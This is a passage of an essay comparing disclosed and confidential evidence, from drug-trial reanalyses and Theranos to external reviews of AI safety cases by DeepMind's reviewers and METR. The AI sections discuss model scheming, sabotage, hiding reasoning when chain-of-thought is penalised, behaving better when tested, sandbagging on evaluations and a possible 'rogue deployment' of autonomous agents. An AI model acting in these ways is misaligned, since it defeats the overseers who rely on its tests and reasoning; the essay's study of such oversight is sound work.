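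*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, the new Cochrane review by Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), analysed 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug shortened the time until symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions, but so few people were admitted that the estimate was compatible with anything from a 43% reduction to a 50% increase. Patients on the drug reported pneumonia one percentage point less often, but no trial had defined pneumonia and no report contained an X-ray or laboratory test confirming it. The drug caused nausea in about one in 28 treated adults and vomiting in about one in 22.

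A year later, *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) reached a more favourable conclusion. It used individual patient records from nine Roche trials, published and unpublished, with 4,328 adults.

| Outcome in adults | Jefferson and colleagues, all treated patients | Dobson and colleagues, patients with confirmed influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | First eased 16.8 hours sooner | All eased 25.2 hours sooner |
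| Chest complications | Pneumonia one percentage point lower, but unconfirmed | Infections needing antibiotics in 4.9%, against 8.7% on placebo |
| Hospital admissions | No significant difference | 0.6%, against 1.7% on placebo |

The two teams disagreed mainly about which patients to count. The trials enrolled people with flu-like symptoms, some of whom had a different illness. Dobson and colleagues emphasised the patients whose tests confirmed influenza, since an influenza drug can't be expected to help anyone else. When they counted everybody, their estimate of how much the drug shortened symptoms fell to 17.8 hours, close to the Cochrane figure. The Cochrane reviewers preferred to count everybody because doctors usually prescribe the drug without waiting for a test. They also argued that the confirmed cases in the Tamiflu and placebo groups might not be comparable if the drug affected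 who tested positive. One way of confirming influenza was to look for a rise in antibodies, and patients on Tamiflu were 8% less likely to show one.

Each team had a potential conflict of interest. Roche paid for the second analysis through an unrestricted grant, although the company had no role in interpreting or reporting the results, according to the acknowledgements reproduced by CEBM (2015), a centre for evidence-based medicine. Tom Jefferson of the Cochrane team had been an expert witness in a lawsuit about the drug. But once both teams had explained their methods, readers could compare the arguments for counting one set of patients or the other without having to guess at motives.

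Disclosure couldn't settle the question about complications because the trials hadn't been designed to answer it. Jefferson and Doshi quote Roche as telling a scientific meeting that it hadn't asked doctors to look for complications and "we weren't that stringent at the time". Before 2013, only people with access to the reports could tell how weak the measurements were, and everyone else could easily suppose that the unpublished trials had measured complications better.

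The FDA had examined the full reports when it approved Tamiflu in 1999, and it had been sceptical all along. It required the label to say that the drug had not been shown to prevent complications such as serious bacterial infections. In 2000 it told Roche that an advertisement claiming a 45% reduction in such infections was "false or misleading". Despite the label, other agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, went on saying that the drug reduced complications. The FDA's careful review therefore did little to correct the belief on which governments were spending money.

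The governments may still have been right to buy the drug. The National Audit Office thought a stockpile was likely to be justified even on more cautious estimates of the drug's effect, because a pandemic would be so costly. Governments learned more about the drug from the opened files, but the decision to buy it also depended on how likely and how severe a pandemic would be.

### Study 329

The best-known reanalysis of a single trial is that of Study 329, which tested paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil and Seroxat. The drug's maker, SmithKline Beecham, ran the trial in the 1990s. It randomly assigned 275 adolescents with depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, a placebo, or an older drug called imipramine. In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues reported in a leading journal of child psychiatry that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated.

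Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Restoring Study 329*, published in the *BMJ* in 2015. They worked from the company's own study report. After a lawsuit, GlaxoSmithKline, which had absorbed SmithKline Beecham, had agreed in 2004 to post details of its trials online. The original protocol named eight outcomes for judging the drugs, and paroxetine did not beat the placebo on any of them. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keller and colleagues had drawn attention to other outcomes, and the drug did better on some of those.

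The change in the evidence on harm was more serious. Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 patients on paroxetine who had thought about suicide, attempted it or harmed themselves. The 2001 paper had counted five, and had placed such events under the heading "emotional lability", which a reader might take to mean moodiness. This vague category made the danger hard to see, even though nothing had been redacted.

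Sorting such events takes judgment, and some of the reanalysts had criticised the trial for years. The original authors stood by their paper. But the reanalysts published their coding, so anyone can examine how they classified each event. Their own access to the evidence was limited. They had to read the individual patients' records, some 77,000 pages, through a remote viewing system so slow that they checked the records of only 93 of the 275 patients.

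The reanalysis also came late. British regulators saw data from the company's trials and advised doctors in 2003 not to give paroxetine to depressed patients under 18. That advice protected new patients 12 years before the public had a full account of Study 329. During that time the 2001 article stayed in the literature, and doctors and researchers could still cite it as evidence that the drug worked.

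### Stealth research and Theranos

Some companies publish almost nothing that an outsider could reanalyse. In *Stealth Research*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in February 2015, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that a growing share of biomedical innovation was taking place outside the scientific literature. His main example was Theranos, a company valued at about $9 billion, which said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. He searched for peer-reviewed papers about the technology and found essentially none. He complained that nobody outside the company could tell whether the tests were accurate, though he didn't claim that they were inaccurate.

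In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos was running most of its tests on other companies' machines. Federal inspectors examined its California laboratory that autumn, and in January 2016 their agency announced that one failure they had found put patients in immediate jeopardy. The failure involved a test used to set doses of a blood thinner, and a wrong result can lead to a stroke or severe bleeding. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own machines, and the government revoked the laboratory's certificate. In 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

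Publication played little part in this. Employees talked to a journalist, and inspectors had the legal power to enter the laboratory and read its records. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital and medical school in New York, tested the product without access to the company. They sent 60 healthy volunteers to have their blood tested by Theranos and by two established laboratories, and reported in 2016 that Theranos flagged results as abnormal about 1.6 times as often as the other two.

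In 2019 Ioannidis and two colleagues found that most of the highest-valued health start-ups had published little or nothing of importance. Even if a lack of publications is often a bad sign, it can't reliably identify fraudulent companies when most honest ones haven't published much either, so it isn't enough to conclude that a company is probably another Theranos. Ioannidis was right in 2015 that outsiders didn't know whether Theranos's tests worked, and that would have been true even if the tests had worked perfectly.

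### DeepMind's published safety case

AI developers have voluntarily published much of what outsiders know about the safety of their models. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading model, arguing that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which here means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model used inside the company would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic "situational awareness" (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause such harm. It used tests to argue that the model lacked these abilities, and it released the tests as well.

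*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by six people, who each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that they wouldn't all adopt the same view. They then checked the logic of each step, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and judged how well the evidence supported each claim. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against relying on the original. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias people naturally have when assessing their own work.

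The reviewers found the scope of the case unclear. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so they had to supply a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services used around the world. It relied on human oversight of the model but didn't describe it in any detail. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had written it as a research exercise.

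The reviewers also challenged the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm within a company. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing such harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people. The reviewers cited two accidents in response. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that lost it more than $460 million within 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got past the normal checks and did enormous damage without anyone trying to hide it.

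The CrowdStrike example refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, but Knight Capital's losses fall below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both examples are weaker evidence about sabotage. A model trying to cause such an accident would still have to identify a change that would do the damage and get it past whoever was checking. That might take some stealth, but perhaps much less than DeepMind assumed, because the model would have to avoid detection only once.

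The reviewers judged that DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tasks. The results gave only weak support to the more important claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use, where it might have other tools and more information. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind hadn't proved that the model was trying its best. That seems a lot to ask, because no current method could prove it.

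A review like this can't show that the model was dangerous, and the reviewers didn't say it was. They held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too strict if DeepMind meant the case as research. They also praised the case as more explicit than most public arguments that an advanced model is safe, and attributed many of its gaps to the field's immaturity.

Most of the reviewers' objections concern definitions and reasoning, which they could examine without reading confidential records. A developer with a good reason to hide its test questions could therefore still publish its argument and get this kind of criticism. When some evidence has to stay secret, the reviewers want the developer to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, let trusted outsiders see it.

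### Published test results without an argument

Most AI developers publish less of their reasoning than DeepMind did in that case. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on their tests for dangerous abilities. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe. The companies had published scores but usually hadn't explained why those scores implied safety or what scores would have changed their minds.

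One of his examples was OpenAI's report on o3, a model that matched or clearly beat human experts on most of a set of tests about biology and laboratory work. OpenAI concluded that o3 was not yet able to give novices meaningful help in creating biological threats, but was close. It didn't explain how it had set that threshold. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether the results were high or low.

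Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless testers gave it suitable tools, instructions and enough attempts. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for a new model on one set of research tasks, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from that model's predecessor on the same tasks. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on another test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, performance on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.

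Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were striking, and he acknowledged that the public information was too limited for a systematic study, so they don't show how large the error typically is. A bad argument for safety also doesn't mean that a model is unsafe. He thought Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, even though Meta's tests hadn't established this, and that Google DeepMind's reported cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest its model was safe. But the examples show that a published score can be as uninformative as a secret one if readers don't know how the testers got it.

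Two of these examples depend on outsiders running the same tests, as METR did before Anthropic's report and the other researchers did after Meta's. They could do this because they had access to the models. In this respect AI is easier to check than a drug, because a clinical trial can't be repeated quickly. The advantage disappears for models that a company uses only internally, and it shrinks if the company tests a version that has no safeguards and isn't available to the public.

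### A standard for reporting tests

Medicine responded to poor reporting with checklists that tell researchers what an article on a trial has to contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a similar standard for AI, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. It covers question-and-answer tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard asks whether a report:

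- explains which danger the test is relevant to and gives a sample question;
- describes how the testers scored the answers and what tools and safeguards the model had;
- gives the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results;
- compares the model with people, or explains why it doesn't;
- states what result would have shown the conclusion to be false, and whether the developer registered this in advance.

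Under the standard, developers should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed in their interpretations. These details could reveal that a judgment was hurried or contested, and they would not help anyone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show any details that might help to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

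A report that followed the standard would answer many of Stein-Perlman's complaints. A report on a weak test could still get full marks, because STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting. For example, a developer could candidly describe a test with 20 easy questions, one attempt at each and a poor comparison group. Readers could at least see that the test was weak.

The history of antidepressants suggests another limitation of STREAM's summary checklist. Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because the FDA already had a list of every trial the companies had registered. The checklist includes items on the details of the tests in a report, but no item for a list of all the tests the developer ran. If a developer ran ten tests and reported only the three most reassuring, its report could still meet every item.

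### Which evidence gets opened

These cases do not show how often there is something bad in secret evidence, because people rarely fight for years to see evidence they expect to be sound. Cochrane's reviewers pursued Roche after learning that a crucial analysis rested on unpublished trials. Study 329 had attracted critics and a lawsuit long before the reanalysis. Doshi and colleagues name three other drugs, Avandia, Neurontin and Vioxx, for which unpublished data radically changed what the public knew. All three led to legal action, and an insider had alerted the authorities about Neurontin.

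Such a sample can be very misleading. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 products have a serious problem hidden in their files. Because of warning signs, critics manage to open half of those 100 files, but they open only 2% of the other 900. Of the 68 files opened, 50 (74%) reveal a serious problem. Anyone who judged by the opened files would think hidden problems were about seven times as common as they are. Reassuring results also attract less attention. The confidential reanalysis of the Six Cities study of air pollution, for instance, largely confirmed the original findings.

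A sample of scandals may also understate the problem, since a company that hides its evidence well enough never appears in it. It is better to start from a complete list, as Turner and colleagues did with the FDA's trials of a whole group of 12 drugs, whether or not anyone had complained about them. For every drug, they found at least one trial that was either unpublished or published as positive when the FDA had judged otherwise. This is much stronger evidence of a general problem than any scandal, although it covers only one kind of drug and concerns exaggerated benefits more than hidden dangers.

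For AI, the safety cases that get published are probably better than the ones that don't. Nobody forced Google DeepMind to publish its safety case, and a company is more likely to volunteer an argument it is proud of. Six part-time reviewers found serious gaps in that case, one of the most explicit available, so the arguments that developers have kept private may well be worse. Some could be better, because an internal document can include confidential details that a public one would have to leave out.

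## What came out when safety evidence was shown to reviewers in confidence?

In a confidential review, an outside party examines unpublished evidence and may publish its verdict but not the evidence. Readers still have to trust someone, but no longer only the party making the claim. In the late 1990s, a team of outsiders reanalysed the private data behind two studies of air pollution. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and the air pollution reanalysis is a useful standard for judging those reviews.

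### Two studies of air pollution

In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported the results of the Harvard Six Cities Study, which had followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years. The death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, and it rose with the amount of fine particles in the air (specks less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across). In 1995 Arden Pope and colleagues found a similar pattern in an American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults, where the death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted cities than in the least polluted ones.

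The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used both studies in 1997 to support new limits on fine particles, and members of Congress and industry began to scrutinise the studies. Some insisted that data produced with federal money should be public, and two decades later this demand led to a US rule against relying on non-public data. Others replied that the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality and had intellectual property rights in the data.

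Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute is a research body that usually gets half its money from the EPA and half from vehicle and engine makers. It held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. According to the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), the team first checked whether the original results were correct, and then whether they depended on how the original researchers had analysed the data.

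The first part supported the original findings. Krewski's team audited a sample of the records and found a few mistakes in how the researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them made no material difference. Using the same data and methods, the team found a gap in death rates of 28% in the Six Cities Study, against the published 26%, and 18% in the Cancer Society study, against 17%. The team couldn't audit the Cancer Society study's pollution measurements, so it built its own set from historical data and got essentially the same results.

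For the second part, the team tested critics' objections. One was that the original analyses hadn't properly allowed for smoking or a sedentary life. The team added information on exercise, lung function and marital status that the published analyses had left out, and the findings barely changed. Another objection was that neither study had considered how pollution changed over the years. When the team allowed for the general decline in fine particles in the six cities, the association with deaths became much weaker but remained statistically significant.

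Other checks also weakened the findings. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar air and similar death rates, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of fine particles. So did including sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, which was itself associated with deaths. But the Cancer Society study's sulphate readings were about 50% too high because of a measurement problem, and correcting them slightly raised the estimated risk. Krewski's team concluded that the extra deaths might be due to more than one component of polluted air.

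So the critics were right about some of the details, but the main finding held up. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reports that a later, extended analysis of the Cancer Society data confirmed the risk and suggested that the effect on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than researchers had thought.

The institute kept the participants' records private but published nearly everything else in a volume of about 300 pages. The volume showed how the estimate changed under each alternative analysis, and included a commentary by a separate panel and a response from the original researchers. The panel warned that the adjustment for neighbouring cities may have gone too far, and that no single study of this kind can establish that pollution causes deaths. Sceptics could therefore argue about which analysis was best without seeing the participants'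 records.

### METR's first review of a risk report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low because the models were unreliable at long, complicated tasks, couldn't reliably hide their reasoning while doing them, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full report, the redactions it planned, a draft critique by one of its internal teams and some raw data from earlier tests.

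Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions under four criteria.

| Criterion | What METR had to judge | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much Anthropic removed, and what kind of material | Fairly small passages, all marked in place, on training methods, data filtering, differences between models and internal research |
| Justification | Whether the stated reasons were true of the passages | They were: each passage was commercially sensitive or could help someone misuse a model |
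| Balance | Whether the redactions fairly weighed Anthropic's interests against the public's interest in transparency | They did: publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or even some harm |
| Materiality | Whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report | Only those on how the models compared with one another were material to its assessment |

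The finding on materiality is probably the most useful to outsiders, who could learn from it that nothing important to METR's judgment was missing except the comparisons between models.

The comparisons mattered because Anthropic had to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4. Part of its evidence was an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the computing power a developer would need to get the same performance with a fixed set of methods. METR recommended that the public report at least summarise this evidence. Anthropic then added that it had shared such an estimate with METR, but it didn't publish the number. METR received some details of the calculation but couldn't directly verify the estimate, so readers who relied on METR on this point were also relying on Anthropic.

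METR also sent Anthropic what it calls an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR expected its own conclusions to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. The assumptions included that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability METR was trying to assess;
- the model had no surprising features, such as a notepad shared between many copies, that METR didn't know about;
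- Anthropic hadn't directly penalised the model in training for writing about deception, cheating or other misbehaviour in its reasoning;
- nobody had observed the model deliberately doing badly on tests at any point in its training;
- METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen.

METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, or even say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. The questions are still useful because they show readers where the argument could fail, much as Barnett and Thiergart's proposed list of assumptions would. Another developer's customers could also ask them.

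METR tried to check the answers by asking Anthropic's employees. It asked the company to let staff read the completed checklist, and got permission to interview people who hadn't yet seen the document. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had done only one interview by the time it published the review, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

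One interview is weak evidence. Suppose an employee has a 30% chance of exposing a false answer, and nobody reports a problem that doesn't exist. An interview in which the employee reports no problem then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, in favour of the answers being true. Ten such interviews would have a combined ratio of about 35, provided the employees knew different things and spoke independently.

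### The answer about training pressure

METR's questions led Anthropic to correct an answer about the chain of thought, the reasoning that models like Opus 4 write out before they act. People and automated monitors can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and Anthropic relied on it in arguing that Opus 4 couldn't hide a deceptive motive.

The reasoning is a less reliable guide if the developer rewarded or penalised it during training. A model that is penalised for writing down a plan to cheat may learn not to cheat, but it may instead learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Its reasoning would look equally innocent in both cases.

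In its answers to the checklist, Anthropic said that such pressure had been negligible. METR asked for more detail on this and four other subjects. Anthropic looked further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the risk report. It later published a document on another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that described how it had dealt with such pressure in several models, including Opus 4.

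The people answering for Anthropic discovered this problem because somebody asked a specific question and wasn't satisfied with a general answer. The episode also gives outsiders a reason to be cautious about a developer's statements on its own training, even when they have no reason to suspect dishonesty, because a large company may not know exactly what it did.

The correction supported one of METR's main disagreements with the report. METR thought that a model might learn to pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without needing to reason about them in writing, especially if training had discouraged it from mentioning them. METR also thought Anthropic had been too quick to dismiss the idea that Opus 4 recognised when it was being tested and behaved better as a result. It complained, too, that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that some kinds of sabotage, such as tampering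 with a future model's training data, were too complex for Opus 4.

Despite its objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 was not very capable. That reasoning is sensible for Opus 4, but the objections would matter more for a model that could carry out long and difficult plans.

The review also improved the public report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original ones than the totals suggest. But anyone who reads only the final report will overestimate how well Anthropic argued before METR became involved.

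### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

METR next reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It published separate assessments of the version it first received and of a revised one, and recommended reading the first. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment (its tests for bad goals and conduct) hadn't caught, which suggested there might be more.

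METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR didn't need confidential access to know this, and the evidence wasn't available when Anthropic decided to release the model. A few weeks without a major incident is also only weak evidence about rare disasters. METR couldn't have considered the January incident involving an early version of the model, because Anthropic didn't find it until August.

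METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's broader February report on automated research and development. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and every less capable model it had made posed at most a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the problem lay in a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could affect the results. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of survey. As an illustration of the sample-size problem, if 15 randomly chosen employees all said that a model couldn't do their jobs, up to 18% of all staff might still think it could, at 95% confidence.

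Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but nobody could have found it from the totals alone. A rival might eventually notice such an error in a published clinical trial by reanalysing the data, but finding one in an internal company survey requires letting someone see the individual answers.

METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's reasoning, which concentrated on whether AI could take over research completely. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research long before then. Critics could have made this objection from the public text alone.

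METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it. But many people were using the model, so somebody would probably have noticed.

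METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for reasons other than Anthropic's evidence, which wasn't good enough. For someone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next report, METR's criticism of the evidence matters more than its agreement with the conclusion.

### The estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

In its largest investigation of Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, dangerous abilities could develop too fast for safety measures to keep up. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, internal surveys and other sensitive data, and held about 15 interviews.

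METR published its findings on 5 November, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length. METR thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. This is the kind of partial speed-up that METR had said was missing from Anthropic's argument in May.

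The clearest published evidence is Anthropic's index of its models' scores on many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Informal employee polls were harder to interpret. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had replied without much thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

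Confidential access made a modest difference to the index. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in a document on its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released. Since 1.7 is well within METR's interval, the public figure wasn't far off. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted most of it.

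Anthropic and METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR could also say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version included a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, although METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected.

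In a statement translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. It said the public therefore couldn't easily assess the evidence, compare it with other sources or reach its own conclusions, and would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal for such important questions.

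The redactions matter more because the evidence is ambiguous. If a reviewer says that a model succeeded at 18 tasks out of 100, readers lose little by not seeing the records, because another competent person would probably count the same number. But two competent people may draw different conclusions from ambiguous evidence, and METR's own team had some disagreements. Readers know what most of the team concluded, but they can't work out whether they would have agreed.

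METR's estimate also rests on unpublished evidence, so readers must rely on METR much as they had to rely on Anthropic. They may have better reasons to trust METR, but they can't check its reasoning the way readers of the air pollution reanalysis could check Krewski's.

### Anthropic's defence of its redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its policy on catastrophic risk, responded on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He called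 this a trade-off, and said he thought the company had made the right decision but was still assessing it.

The safety argument is plausible, because publishing a technique that makes AI research much faster could help every competitor, including careless ones. But the same redactions would protect Anthropic's lead over those competitors, so the company would have wanted to make many of them even if they did nothing for safety. An outsider can't tell how many of the redacted passages would have helped others, or whether Anthropic could have published rough figures without giving away the methods.

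Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that many people found alarming, which counts against the idea that it was using the redactions to hide bad news. However, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear that its products are improving twice as fast. Its willingness to publish is therefore hard to interpret, even if the conclusion could have hurt it with regulators.

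METR also reported a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it knew. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as without AI. METR read that report, a private version of it, and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

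The August statement and METR's figure of two measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with and without AI, while METR compared the improvement of models in two periods, so the numbers alone don't show that Anthropic was wrong. METR's judgment that the public report understated the acceleration is more damaging, because METR had read the private version. But the redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, so readers can't tell how large the understatement was or whether it would have changed Anthropic's rating of the risk.

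Thezvi wanted fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if Anthropic wouldn't have allowed the investigation otherwise. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full report. People outside METR could then examine the evidence without competitors seeing it, provided that Congress kept it confidential.

### Criticising an argument and building one

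In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR started from an argument Anthropic had written. A critic in this position can point out that a survey is too small or that a conclusion doesn't follow. But if the argument fails, the critic has shown only that the developer hasn't proved its claim. The critic is also likely to concentrate on the dangers the developer chose to discuss, although a good one will look for others.

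An assessor can instead start from a possible disaster and work out what evidence would show how likely it is. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used the models. METR looked at what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try and whether they would get the opportunity.

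METR's main conclusion, as summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. This conclusion is cautious, and a minimal rogue deployment is far from a catastrophe. But METR could examine the danger without any of the companies having to make this argument first.

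METR gave each of the four companies a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed. At the start of the public report, METR said that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of the companies had been important to its conclusions. This gives readers much more reason to engage with the argument, because most of what matters to it is in the public report. METR couldn't say the same about its investigation of Anthropic in November.

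The May review of Anthropic's research section shows why it helps to test the model as well as examine the argument. METR's criticism of the argument showed that the survey couldn't support a rating of "very low", but its own tests of Opus 4.6 gave it grounds for accepting the rating. Without those tests, METR could have said only that Anthropic hadn't proved its case, which would have been little help to someone deciding whether to use the model.

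An independent argument usually requires more access and time. It can also contain mistakes, and the developer may be the only other party with enough information to find them. The Health Effects Institute addressed this by having a separate panel examine Krewski's work before publication. A second reviewer with the same access as METR could check METR's work, which would be especially valuable where the public can't see the evidence.

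### What the reviewers could not verify

The reviewers of the pollution studies and of Anthropic both had to work with some facts they couldn't confirm. Krewski's team couldn't audit the Cancer Society study's pollution data, but it could reconstruct them from other records of the air in American cities. METR couldn't do this for Anthropic's estimate of effective compute in 2025, because the relevant records belonged to Anthropic and no outside organisation had measured it.

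METR can test some models without a company's help, and it lists several such evaluations of the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen. These tests can show what a released model can do, but not whether the developer penalised the model's written reasoning in training or how the model compares with the developer's unreleased ones.

Reviewers also struggle to tell whether they have seen everything relevant. In the November investigation, Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive, although METR says it did so in only a few cases. The interviews also excluded particularly sensitive subjects. METR found no sign of an obstacle that would stop further progress over the next year, such as a shortage of data or computing power. But it wasn't confident in this assessment, because it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times as it received more detailed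 information.

A reviewer also can't ask for a record that nobody at the company knows is important. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, because a statement that staff have found nothing worrying means little if they haven't looked hard.

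## When does a confidential reviewer's verdict deserve trust?

When METR reads a company's private evidence and agrees with its safety claim, the public depends on METR's word as well as the company's, and METR can't show all its evidence either. Another organisation could check METR's work, but people would then have to trust that organisation, and so on without end.

The regress is less of a problem if each step gives people better grounds for trust than the step before. A hospital manager can't check what METR concluded from a redacted passage, but she can find out who funds METR, who decided what it would look at and whether it was free to publish. Goldman's advice to novices choosing between experts relies partly on such facts. A company can also publish the terms of a review without revealing secrets.

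### How a warning can get lost

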